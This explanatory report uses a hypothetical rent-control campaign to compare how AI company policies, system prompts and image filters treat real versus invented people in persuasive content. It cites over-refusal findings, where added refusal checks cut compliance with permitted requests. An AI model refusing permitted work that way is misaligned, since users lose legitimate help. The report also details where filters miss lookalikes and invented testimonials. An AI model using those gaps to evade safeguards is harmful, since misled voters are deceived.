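# Should AI assistants treat invented people differently from real people in persuasive content?

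## What counts as a real person, an invented person and persuasive content?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text on request, and some also make pictures, audio or video. People use them to produce persuasive content, meaning content that aims to change what an audience believes, feels or does, such as a mattress advertisement, a charity appeal or a leaflet for a candidate. Such content usually includes people, such as a customer who praises the mattress or a pensioner who explains her vote. Some of these people are real and others are invented, and the companies behind the assistants often have stricter or otherwise different rules for the real ones. Discussing whether assistants should draw that line requires clear terms, and a single case can illustrate most of them.

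### One campaign, four requests

Rent-control votes are an ordinary part of local politics. Hall (2026), in *Santa Monica Council Revises Rent Control Ballot Measure*, reported that the Santa Monica city council narrowed its measure for the November ballot after legal warnings. Suppose another city is about to vote on a rent-control measure, and a campaign in favour of it asks an assistant for four items.

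- (A) A leaflet with a quotation from the city's real mayor: "No nurse should have to leave the city she works in." The mayor never said it.
- (B) A web page on which "Rosa, 58, a Latina nurse" tells readers that her rent went up by $600 a month last year and that the measure would let her stay. There is no Rosa, and nothing on the page gives that away.
- (C) The same page with the same Rosa, and above her words the line "Rosa is an illustration, not an actual tenant."
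- (D) A poster of an unnamed woman with a megaphone, whose face closely resembles that of a real woman who leads the local tenants' union.

The mayor, Rosa and the woman on the poster are all depicted persons, meaning people, real or not, whom a piece of content shows, voices, quotes or describes.

A likeness is whatever lets people recognise a real individual, such as a name, a face or a voice. Item A uses the mayor's name and item D uses a face. Company policies can be less clear. OpenAI's usage policies bar using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and give a photorealistic image and a voice as examples. A name printed under a made-up sentence is not among the examples, but they follow the word "including", so the policy could still cover it.

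The woman on the poster is a lookalike, meaning an unnamed figure whom viewers would take for a particular real person. The definition depends on the viewers, whatever the campaign intended. The campaign may have uploaded the tenant leader's photograph, or it may have asked for "a tenant organiser with a megaphone" and got the resemblance by chance. Either way, the tenant leader's neighbours will see her in the poster. People across town who have never met her will see a stranger, so the same face can be a lookalike for one audience but not for another.

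Rosa is an invented person because she doesn't correspond to any actual individual. A large city may well have a 58-year-old Latina nurse called Rosa, but the Rosa on the page is still invented as long as nobody would think the page was about that nurse. If the campaign had interviewed three tenants and merged them into one, Rosa would still be invented, even if each of her sentences came from one of them. A tenant who speaks under a changed name is a real person.

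Rosa's age, sex, ethnicity and occupation are demographic traits, attributes that place a person in a group. The mayor has them too, along with a record, a reputation and a press office. Rosa has almost nothing else, and readers may apply what they learn from her to nurses or Latina tenants in general.

B is a testimonial and C is an illustration. A testimonial is a statement presented as the actual experience or opinion of the person depicted. An illustration is a depiction that the audience should understand as an example, not as evidence that the person exists. A is also a testimonial, but it is false in a different way from B, because the mayor is a real person who did not say the words, whereas Rosa is invented. The $600 figure may be accurate in both B and C. If rents in the city did rise that much, C uses an example to make a true point, while B makes the same point but also falsely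 claims that a real tenant came forward to say so.

### Real or invented, fact or fiction

Whether a depicted person is real is a separate question from whether the content presents the depiction as fact. The two are easy to confuse because "fictional" can describe a person who does not exist or a story that nobody should believe. Real people often appear in obvious fiction. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) opens with a political advertisement from July 2026 in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor. The advertisement attributes invented words to Newsom, much as item A does to the mayor, but few viewers will conclude that the machine exists.

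| | Presented as fact | Presented as fiction or as an example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real person** | A: the mayor's invented quotation. D, for viewers who recognise the tenant leader | Newsom at the controls of the robotic machine |
| **Invented person** | B: Rosa as an actual tenant | C: Rosa as a declared illustration |

A depiction can change columns even if nobody redraws it. If a supporter takes a screenshot of item C and crops out the top line, it becomes item B. Putting that line in small print can have much the same effect, because a reader in a hurry may miss it. The robotic machine is less vulnerable to this because its absurdity is in the picture itself.

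Rules about depicted persons tend to follow either the rows or the columns of this table. An identity rule depends on whether the depicted person is a real individual. A deception rule depends on whether the content gives its audience a false belief that matters to the audience's decision. Content presented as fact is not necessarily deceptive, since the left-hand column also includes the mayor's genuine words, accurately quoted.

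Both kinds of rule prohibit A and allow C, but they differ on the other two cells. An identity rule with no exception for satire would prohibit the Newsom advertisement and allow Rosa's false testimonial. A deception rule would allow the advertisement, and it would prohibit the testimonial if Rosa's existence affects how people vote, which somebody would have to show.

Item D is difficult for both rules. An identity rule requires someone to decide how close a resemblance must be before it counts. A deception rule depends on what viewers come to believe, which is presumably that the tenant leader backs the measure. If she does back it, that belief is true, and her only complaint is that nobody asked her.

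### Does a deepfake need a real person?

Public debate about synthetic people often uses the word "deepfake", but writers disagree about whether a deepfake must involve a real person. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, examined 826 peer-reviewed publications from 2017 to 2025 and found a definition, stated or implied, in 659 of them. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract each definition and sort it by where the depicted identity comes from. In 628 papers (95.3%), the definition includes replacing one identity with another, as when software puts an actress's face on someone else's body. In 60 (9.1%), it includes changing an attribute such as age or expression while keeping the person's identity. In 39 (5.9%), it includes wholly invented identities. The percentages total more than 100% because a paper could fall into several categories.

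The sorting is rough. The researchers hand-corrected the classifications of 120 papers where the model's reasoning pointed to one category and its answer gave another, but some questionable classifications remain. For example, the list puts two papers under replacement even though their definitions don't require a real person. A 2019 paper by Durall and colleagues defines deepfakes, in the model's summary, as realistic AI-generated face images, and a paper by Weiss applies the word to machine-written text comments. The true share of definitions that allow for invented people is therefore probably somewhat above 5.9%.

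The recommendation Liu and colleagues draw from this is open to question. They suggest that wholly invented identities "might face minimal restrictions", since no actual person loses control of a face or a voice. But by their own count, 31 of the 39 papers on invented identities describe deceptive uses, in which the viewer takes the figure for a real person, as with Rosa in item B. They also propose separate rules aimed at deceptive intent, which might cover her, but then the identity category would have little effect on how she is regulated.

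Under the European Union's AI Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI, that looks or sounds like "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that people would wrongly take for the real thing. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) ask whether a face must belong to a real person or need only be sufficiently similar to real persons. If it must belong to a real person, a photorealistic portrait of Rosa falls outside the definition, and the poster in D is a borderline case. If similarity is enough, the portrait might well qualify, because it looks like the sort of person who exists. The definition doesn't cover text, so the mayor's false quotation isn't a deepfake in writing but could become one if spoken in a cloned voice.

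If a company promises to block deepfakes without defining the term, it is therefore unclear whether the promise covers Rosa. From here on, this report uses "deepfake" in the narrow sense of realistic synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

### Four places that shape an assistant's behaviour

The response the campaign gets depends on the AI company's usage policy, the system prompt, the model's training and the filters outside the model. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes all four at Anthropic.

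A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its AI system. It covers conduct that the assistant cannot observe, such as where a leaflet ends up. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people and creating fake personas to mislead an audience, but it exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit fake testimonials, fake endorsements and producing campaign messages at scale for or against a ballot measure, regardless of who appears in the messages. If ChatGPT declined to write item C for a mass mailing, the reason might be the rule on campaign messages at scale rather than the use of Rosa.

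A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) reproduces the April 2026 prompt for the model Claude Opus 4.7, which tells the model to avoid persuasive content that attributes made-up quotations to real public figures. This rule covers the mayor. The tenant leader may or may not be a public figure, and Rosa isn't one.

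Outsiders see only part of this layer. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for its coding tool, Claude Code. He also concludes, partly from the model's own description of its instructions, that some sections of the app's prompt are unpublished. OpenAI does not publish its system instructions, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco.

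A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline a kind of request. Companies write down the behaviour they want, but the model only approximates it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives four reasons why a model's behaviour may differ from the text. Training may lag behind the latest version, it can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. One possible result is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the rules allow. For instance, a model that has learned to decline invented quotations from politicians might also decline to quote a mayor accurately.

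Filters are separate systems that inspect requests and results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check on the request before it reaches the image model, followed by a monitor that examines the input text and images and the finished picture. Anthropic runs classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt during a conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A filter can be stricter than the policy it serves, and Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A filter can also lack information it needs. If the campaign's designer downloads a portrait of Rosa and adds the words "is an illustration" later in layout software, the filter inspects the same picture for B as for C.

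A rule can exist in one of these places and be missing from another. The policy is written for customers, while the system prompt is written for the model. A prompt can be changed by editing its text, whereas changing a trained refusal requires more training. Anthropic states that updates to its published prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software. A firm that uses the API to sell leaflet-writing software to campaigns therefore has to supply its own instructions. Unless it copies the sentence about public figures, its prompt will not rule out item A. The usage policy still binds the firm, and the model may still decline because of its training. Item B is already missing from the app's prompt, since the policy mentions fake personas but the prompt's sentence about public figures does not cover Rosa.

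## What do the written rules for AI assistants say?

OpenAI and Anthropic revise their rules often, so each clause needs a date. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on 21 October 2026, and they took effect on 20 November. Anthropic rewrote parts of Claude's system prompt on 1 September. Neither revision changed the wording on real people much. OpenAI's clause covers anyone who has a likeness, while the sentence in Claude's prompt covers only public figures.

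### OpenAI's likeness clause

The likeness clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies only if consent is missing and the use "could confuse authenticity". The clause is not new. An earlier copy of the policies, hosted by the software company Databricks, has the same words, and the October changelog mentions model training, teenagers, high-stakes decisions and national security but not likeness.

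If the mayor's press office approves the invented sentence in item A, the clause no longer applies, even though she never spoke the words and readers will assume she did. That is probably the right result, since press offices write quotations for politicians all the time. The clause also allows for satire, though it doesn't mention it. If the campaign prints an obvious cartoon of the mayor wrestling a landlord, and nobody has asked her, the clause doesn't apply because nobody would think the cartoon was real.

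Item D is harder. The "could confuse" standard is easy to meet and doesn't require intent to deceive, which counts against the campaign. But if the face on the poster resembles the tenant leader's by chance, it isn't clear that anyone made "use" of her likeness. That excuse is much weaker if the campaign notices the resemblance and prints the poster anyway.

The likeness clause appears under the heading "Respect privacy", next to bans on face-recognition databases and on inferring people's emotions at work. OpenAI thus treats using a person's likeness mainly as a wrong to that person. The document protects the audience separately, through a ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". That ban matters for Rosa because the likeness clause applies only to a real "someone", and she is invented. OpenAI does not define deceit or say how much a false belief has to matter to count as deceit.

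### Campaign rules that apply whoever appears

OpenAI has tighter restrictions for politics, which it explains in its help article on campaigning. It defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. The restrictions apply to every user, so a tenant who likes a rent-control measure is under the same restrictions as the official campaign.

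The rule would stop some uses of Rosa that involve no deception. For example, the campaign might want five versions of the declared illustration from item C, with Rosa the nurse for one neighbourhood, a retired bus driver for another and a young father for a third. Even if every version said that the person was an illustration, OpenAI would prohibit this, because its list of banned uses includes individualised or segmented messages, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI says the limits give the public, civil society and governments time to adapt to AI, a reason that applies whether or not Rosa exists.

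The article doesn't give the number of messages that makes a campaign "scaled". It suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled content or automates its distribution. A single leaflet text that a printer copies 40,000 times might be allowed under that test, since the assistant wrote it only once. It might also count as scaled, because the definition covers distribution as well as generation. The 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explicitly counts images and video as messaging, and it lists "everyday writing" among the things campaigns may do. A campaign could reasonably describe a leaflet as everyday writing.

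The help article bans fake endorsements and testimonials, including fake voter letters, comments and other astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The bans depend on whether the item is fake, so they apply equally to item A, a fake endorsement attributed to the mayor, who is real, and item B, a fake testimonial attributed to Rosa, who is invented. It is less clear how they apply to a composite. If the campaign interviewed three tenants and merged their accounts into Rosa, every sentence might be true of one of them, and the article gives no guidance on whether the result is a fake testimonial.

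OpenAI lets its tools help draft or edit remarks that a person will deliver, such as speeches, scripts and talking points. The campaign can therefore produce item A honestly. The mayor can ask ChatGPT for a line about nurses, say it at a rally, and let the leaflet quote her. A real nurse whose rent rose by $600 can likewise get help with her statement to the city council. If her rent did not rise, she would be giving a fake testimonial in person, and it's hard to see why the allowance for spoken remarks should cover that.

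OpenAI's election page also mentions a ban on deception about the origin of AI-generated content. The ban concerns who made the content, not whom it shows. Item B breaks it by presenting generated words as Rosa's own. Item C probably doesn't, because the line above Rosa's words discloses that she isn't an actual tenant and doesn't indicate whether a person or a machine wrote them. If a reader assumes that a human copywriter did, the item hasn't caused that mistake.

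### The sentence in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic has published Claude's prompts for long enough that anyone can trace how its sentence about real people developed.

| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, October and November 2024 | No sentence on fictional characters or public figures |
| Sonnet 3.7, 24 February 2025 | Allows creative content with fictional characters; avoids real, named public figures; avoids persuasive content with fictional quotes from "real public people or offices" |
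| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, autumn 2025 | The same, with "real public figures" in place of "people or offices" |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | The same as in autumn 2025 |
| Opus 4.8, then Fable 5, between April and September 2026 | The same, with two sentences joined into one |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | The same, with a note that another rule covers drawing fictional characters |

The early entries in the table come from Anthropic's archive of its prompts, and the autumn 2025 wording comes from an Anthropic page of that period. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial side-by-side comparison, shows the same sentence in the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The newest wording is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026). Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable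 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The sentence has stayed through several changes of model, so it may well be in the Fable 5.2 prompt too, but that doesn't prove it is.

The change from "people or offices" to "figures" may have left some cases uncovered, though it looks like a minor wording edit. Under the February 2025 wording, Claude was to avoid a made-up statement from "the city housing department" in a persuasive leaflet. A department is an office, not a figure, so the later wording doesn't obviously cover it.

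The prompts for Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 list "election material" among the kinds of malicious code that Claude does not write. Read strictly, this is a mistake, because a leaflet isn't code, but a model might have taken it as a reason to decline all four of the campaign's requests, including the harmless one. The Opus 4.7 prompt has the same list without the phrase, so by April 2026 the model's instructions no longer singled out election material, though they still included the sentence about public figures.

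The current sentence in Anthropic's prompt for Claude says that Claude "is happy to write creative content involving fictional characters", "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures", and avoids persuasive content that gives such figures fictional quotes. The second part is presumably about creative writing, and the third extends the caution to persuasion. Anthropic can't have meant the second part to cover all content, since that would rule out a factual biography of a mayor, and the same prompt says that Claude can discuss virtually any topic factually.

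On that reading, the sentence covers not only item A but also the advertisement with Gavin Newsom and the robotic machine, because it makes no exception for satire. Several other cases are less clear:

- An invented scene without a quotation. A campaign page might describe the mayor stopping on her way to work to comfort an evicted family. She says nothing in the scene, so it contains no fictional quote, and a campaign page may or may not be creative content.
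- A draft for approval. If the mayor's own press officer asks for a quotation, Claude has to decide whether words that she will read and sign off are "fictional". The sentence has no counterpart to OpenAI's condition about consent.
- A private individual. Suppose the leaflet names a local landlord who owns one building and has him say that tenants should be grateful. He is real and named, but he isn't a public figure, so the sentence doesn't protect him. OpenAI's clause at least might, because it applies to "someone".

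The verb "avoids" is also fairly soft. Anthropic can state an absolute ban when it wants one, as it does with "NEVER" in capitals in the prompt's child-safety rules.

### Drawings of characters and drawings of people

The note that Anthropic added in September 2026 refers to a new rule against drawing known characters, mascots and brand figures. Willison links the accompanying ban on song lyrics to lawsuits from music publishers, and he suggests that the rule on drawings appeared because Claude now draws well enough with code for copyright to matter.

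The rule covers lookalikes, so Claude is to consider whom or what the drawing as a whole would show, even if the request leaves out the name. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog but never mentions Sonic. Claude declines and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the request and got the axolotl. Claude is also not to explain what would bring a drawing closer to the protected original.

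None of this applies to the tenant leader in item D. The sentence about real people covers only writing about named public figures, and the poster is a drawing of an unnamed woman. If the campaign asked Claude to draw a woman with a megaphone and then adjust her hair, glasses and jacket until she resembled the tenant leader, neither that sentence nor the rule on characters would prevent Claude from doing so. In drawings, the prompt gives Sonic more protection against lookalikes than it gives her. Other texts may still protect her, and the specialised image generators have their own filters.

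### Anthropic's policy and Claude's constitution

Anthropic's usage policy fills some of these gaps. Its ban on impersonating real people isn't limited to public figures, so it gives the landlord some protection. Its ban on fake personas covers Rosa in item B. Its exemption for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction allows item C, and would also allow the Newsom advertisement if viewers can tell what it is. The instructions to the model are therefore stricter on satire than the rules for the customer.

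Anthropic loosened its election policy in September 2025, replacing a broad restriction on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters and on using profiles of individuals to target them. A campaign that sent every household the same honest message featuring an invented person, labelled as invented, would therefore be less likely to break the rules for Claude than those for ChatGPT.

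The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, applies its honesty rules to Claude's sincere assertions, and persuasive writing at a user's request doesn't count as lying. So Claude doesn't lie to the campaign when it writes Rosa's testimonial, because the campaign knows she is invented. The honesty rules don't settle whether Claude should help the campaign mislead its readers. Under the constitution, Claude decides that by weighing harms and benefits, and there is no specific rule about invented witnesses.

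Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, Claude should also present the best case that defenders of a position would make and end with opposing views or disputed facts, even where it agrees with the position. A campaign worker who requests the page can delete that ending before putting it online, and voters who read Rosa's story would then not see it. The prompt also tells Claude to be wary of humour and creative content based on stereotypes, which could matter if the page relied on clichés about Latina nurses.

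### Google and xAI

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) prohibits impersonating an individual, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. This rule could apply to a leaflet in which Abraham Lincoln endorses rent control. OpenAI's rule is harder to apply there because it has a condition about consent, and nobody can ask Lincoln. Google's rule is narrower than OpenAI's in another respect, because it requires an intention to deceive. It doesn't cover a poster that resembles the tenant leader by accident, no matter how many of her neighbours are fooled. Rosa is not a real individual who could be impersonated, so item B falls under the policy's general ban on deceptive actions instead.

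xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, took a more permissive line in its acceptable use policy of January 2025. It mostly required users to obey the law, and its examples of unlawful use included violating a person's right of publicity, the legal right to control commercial use of one's identity. It had nothing as specific as OpenAI's list of prohibited campaign uses. Under a policy of this kind, the answer for the mayor or the tenant leader depends on where the campaign is, since laws on publicity and defamation differ from place to place.

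### The four requests under each text

| | A: the mayor's invented quotation | B: Rosa as an actual tenant | C: Rosa as a declared illustration | D: the lookalike on the poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, likeness clause (November 2026) | Prohibits, if a printed name is a likeness | No rule | No rule | Prohibits, if a chance resemblance is a "use" |
| OpenAI, ban on deceit (November 2026) | Prohibits | Prohibits | Allows | Prohibits, if the poster misleads people about her support |
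| OpenAI, campaigning restrictions (2026) | Prohibits | Prohibits | Allows a single text, prohibits scaled or tailored ones | Prohibits at scale, or as deceptive synthetic media |
| Claude's prompt, sentence on real people (September 2026) | Tells Claude to avoid it | No rule | Allows, if the page is creative content | No rule |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Prohibits | Prohibits | Allows | Prohibits, if resemblance amounts to impersonation |
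| Google, prohibited-use policy (December 2024) | Prohibits, if meant to deceive | Prohibits, if meant to deceive | Allows | Allows an accidental resemblance |
| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Depends on publicity and defamation law | Depends on the law on fraud and elections | Allows | Depends on publicity law |

A request has to comply with all of the company's texts, so a single prohibition rules it out. The rules in the table therefore allow less use of invented people than the wording about fictional characters might suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a rule against item B, but none has a rule against Rosa as such. The only real obstacle to item C is OpenAI's limit on scaled campaigning.

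OpenAI's campaigning restrictions, including the explicit ban on fake testimonials, don't apply to a mattress advertisement. That leaves only the word "deceit" to cover a company that invents a delighted customer. Anthropic's ban on fake personas still applies, because it isn't limited to politics. The sentence in Claude's prompt isn't either, so it covers invented praise attributed to an actor who never slept on the mattress, just as it covers an invented endorsement from the mayor.

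### Which clauses are identity rules?

The sentence in Claude's prompt is the clearest identity rule of the set. It applies because the figure is real, even when no reader would be fooled. xAI's reference to the right of publicity is also an identity rule, though courts and legislatures decide what that right means.

OpenAI's likeness clause is partly an identity rule, because it protects only real people, but it also requires a risk that someone will mistake the content for the real thing. Google's impersonation clause has the same structure, with a stricter test of intent. Content about an invented person never triggers clauses like these, and content that uses a real person's likeness triggers them only when it also involves some confusion or deceit.

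The bans on deceit, fake testimonials, fake endorsements and fake personas are deception rules. They would apply to a real tenant who lied about her rent as much as to Rosa. OpenAI's ban on misleading people about the origin of content is also a deception rule, although the false belief is about the author rather than the person depicted. The limit on scaled campaigning is different because it regulates volume and distribution, so it can stop honest messages about both real and invented people.

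An assistant also needs different information to apply the two kinds of rule. When a campaign asks for a quotation from the mayor, the request includes her office and usually her name, so the assistant can apply an identity rule immediately. When the campaign asks for a few lines from "Rosa, 58, a nurse", the assistant can't tell whether Rosa is a real tenant who is waiting to approve a draft, a composite of three interviews or an invention. It also can't see whether the finished page will label her as an illustration. To apply a deception rule properly, it would have to ask the campaign about both and rely on the answer.

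## How do image and video generators screen for real people?

When the rent-control campaign asks for a picture, the assistant passes the request to an image model, which has its own automated checks. Software has to do nearly all of this checking because the volume is so large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools.

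### One poster, three checks

Suppose the campaign uploads the mayor's press photograph and asks for a realistic poster of her handing door keys to a nurse, with the line "No nurse should have to leave the city she works in" underneath as the mayor's words. The mayor is real, but the nurse is invented.

The first check happens before the image model receives the request. In Images 2.5, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described "safety classifiers" for this check. Classifiers typically sort requests into preset categories, whereas a language model can, at least in principle, consider what a poster is for. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the change.

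In the second check, a monitor examines the text and the uploaded photograph. OpenAI describes the monitor as a model trained to reason about content policies and the intent of a request, and says the system analyses images and text together to catch malicious edits. The press photograph and the sentence about nurses are harmless on their own, but together they falsely attribute the sentence to the mayor.

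In the third check, the monitor examines the finished poster before the campaign sees it. Image models add details that nobody requested, so an innocent request can still produce a forbidden picture.

The nurse's half of the poster should pass all three checks, since a picture of a nurse receiving keys breaks no rule. The mayor's half is harder to predict. If the request says she never spoke the sentence, there are good grounds for refusing it at the first check. Otherwise, the system can't distinguish an invented quotation from one her press office approved.

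The check on the request and the check on the image catch many of the same violations. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to break its policies, and a grading model classified 685 of the 3,112 resulting images as violations. The check on the request would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the check on the image 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. These figures cover all of OpenAI's image policies, including those on sex and violence, so the rates for real people could be quite different.

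Extra checks also cause over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares an earlier image system with and without refusals by the chat model. On prompts based on the work of outside testers, the refusals raised the safety score from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, the second score barely changed (99.6% to 99.3%). The over-refusal therefore mainly affected requests close to what the rules prohibit, and a request for a campaign poster of a politician is probably one of those.

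### From deleted names to consent records

OpenAI has changed its approach to real people several times. In 2023 it tried to keep public figures out of its pictures altogether. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote requests for the image model DALL·E 3. In a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, his name became "a political leader", and in a request for LeBron James as a jockey, his became "a professional basketball player". In effect, the system replaced a real person with an invented one of the same occupation, which makes sense only if the invented person is safer to depict.

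The rewriting also gave generic people more specific attributes. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions when a request was vague. This sometimes went wrong, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles.

Even with names deleted, an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure from a description as loose as "a famous pop-star". OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that looked for public figures in finished images. In a test using 500 machine-written requests for public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero in the launch version. Of 500 harder prompts from trial users, the system refused nearly 63%, and about 0.7%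 still produced a public figure.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it stopped trying to block images of adult public figures and let them opt out instead. It cited the value of educational, historical, satirical and political images. Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company also did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone the model could depict opt out. The company also wanted to stop refusing requests such as making a person's eyes "look more Asian", because refusing implied that the feature was offensive.

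An opt-out leaves it to the people depicted to object if they don't want to be generated from a text prompt. A film star has an agent to fill in the form, but the mayor of a mid-sized city may not know that the form exists or whether the model can draw her. The rule for uploaded photographs was stricter. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required users to get explicit consent before editing a picture of any real individual.

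Sora 2, a model that made video with sound, relied more on consent. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) says the model blocked depictions of all real people except those who had agreed through a feature called cameo, which stored a person's likeness and let them control its use. Dead people can't enrol, and Fortune (2025) reported that after users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI said estates could ask it to keep a likeness out of cameos. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI and Hollywood figures issued a joint statement promising stronger protection for the voices and faces of people who had not opted in.

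By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that people could withdraw access to their character at any time, and could see and delete any video that included it, even another user's draft. Users could also animate photographs of friends and family if they attested that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI put stricter limits on these videos than on those made with characters, possibly because it had only the uploader's word that the people had agreed.

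One day after publishing that account, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products, so the closure doesn't show that the consent system had failed. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

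The remaining safeguards are the three checks in Images 2.5 and a usage policy that requires consent if a likeness could confuse people. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI doesn't state whether public figures can still opt out, and it describes no replacement for Sora's consent records.

### Matching a person and judging a use

A system can check for a real person by comparing a name with a list, a face with reference pictures, or a request with a record of consent. Each method requires someone to have already entered that person into the system, and companies have mostly done this for famous people. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to developers, lists a "Celebrity" filter that checks both the prompt and the finished image for photorealistic celebrities. For people in general, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a setting based on age, with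 options such as adults only or everyone including minors.

Recognising a face doesn't establish whether the person has consented. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's forum, a developer called Xerost complained that a Google video model had rejected an artist's photograph despite a signed licence from the artist. This is one unverified post, but the problem is plausible because a licence doesn't change the photograph being checked. Google has a partial answer for its video generator Veo, since Google Cloud's description of the celebrity filter mentions a list of approved projects.

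Matching does little to protect private individuals. A filter that has no data on the name or face of the real woman who leads the tenants' union can't distinguish her from Rosa. In practice, these filters separate people the system recognizes from people it doesn't, rather than real people from invented ones. A company could try to close this gap by collecting reference photographs of everyone, but it would be strange to build a face-recognition database to protect people's privacy, and OpenAI itself bans customers from using its services for such databases without consent.

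Some filters don't check whether a person is real. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a classifier, mainly to protect children, that sorts uploaded pictures into three classes: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult and a photorealistic child. A convincing synthetic portrait of Rosa would presumably go into the same class as a snapshot of the tenant leader, since both look like photographs of an adult.

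Rosa presents a different technical problem because the system has no record to match her against and nobody whose consent it could check. Whether her portrait deceives anyone depends on the page where it appears, which the system may never receive. If the campaign asks for the whole page as one image, the monitor can read the testimonial, but a real tenant's page could look the same.

OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty with Sora 2, writing that some misuse is "more contextual" and requires additional information, and that some deceptive content is "not easily detectable by classifiers". It relied partly on user reports and human review to find patterns of misuse, and could then remove videos or penalise accounts. These measures can work against a campaign that posts fifty fake tenants on one platform, but they are less useful against a single printed leaflet, which voters may have read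 before anyone complains.

The published filter categories fit this pattern. Google's list has no category for false claims made through an invented person. OpenAI's test results for Images 2.5 put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other" and include no equivalent for invented people. These categories are fairly weak evidence of what the filters catch, because OpenAI's monitor reasons about policy and the policy bans deceit. Some test prompts in OpenAI's "Political" category may also involve invented voters.

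OpenAI's account of its image safeguards doesn't mention asking the user whether Rosa exists or how the page will label her. Those questions might make an honest campaign realise that it needs a label, though a dishonest one could lie.

### Why lookalikes fall between the two

The poster in item D shows a woman with a megaphone who resembles the tenant leader. If the campaign uploaded the tenant leader's photograph, the monitor can detect that the source is a realistic picture of a person and that the request depicts her as a campaigner, although it may be unable to determine who she is or whether she agreed. A faithful copy is also easier to make than it used to be, since OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs.

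If the resemblance arose by chance, the first two checks have no suspicious photograph or name to find. Only the check on the finished image can catch it, and that check requires information about what the tenant leader looks like. OpenAI used this kind of check to deal with celebrities that DALL·E 3 generated without being asked, but it worked because the classifier could recognise celebrities. A chance likeness of a local organiser is therefore much harder to catch than one of a pop star.

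Even with a good reference picture, someone has to decide how close a resemblance must be for the filter to block an image. A strict filter will block invented people who happen to look like someone famous, while a lenient one will miss lookalikes that the person's friends would recognise. Another user of Google's forum, VASANTH_JANY, complained that a filter had begun to flag a completely invented character as a prominent person. The post appears to be poor evidence that this happened, because it still contains template text asking the writer to choose between "fully AI-generated" and "my own original, custom images". Still, any filter based on resemblance will sometimes make this error.

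The tenant leader and her neighbours can judge the resemblance better than the software can. Sora's characters feature made some use of people's own judgement by showing them the drafts that included them, but only when a user had selected their character, so it wouldn't have alerted her to an accidental lookalike.

### What provenance marks can and cannot show

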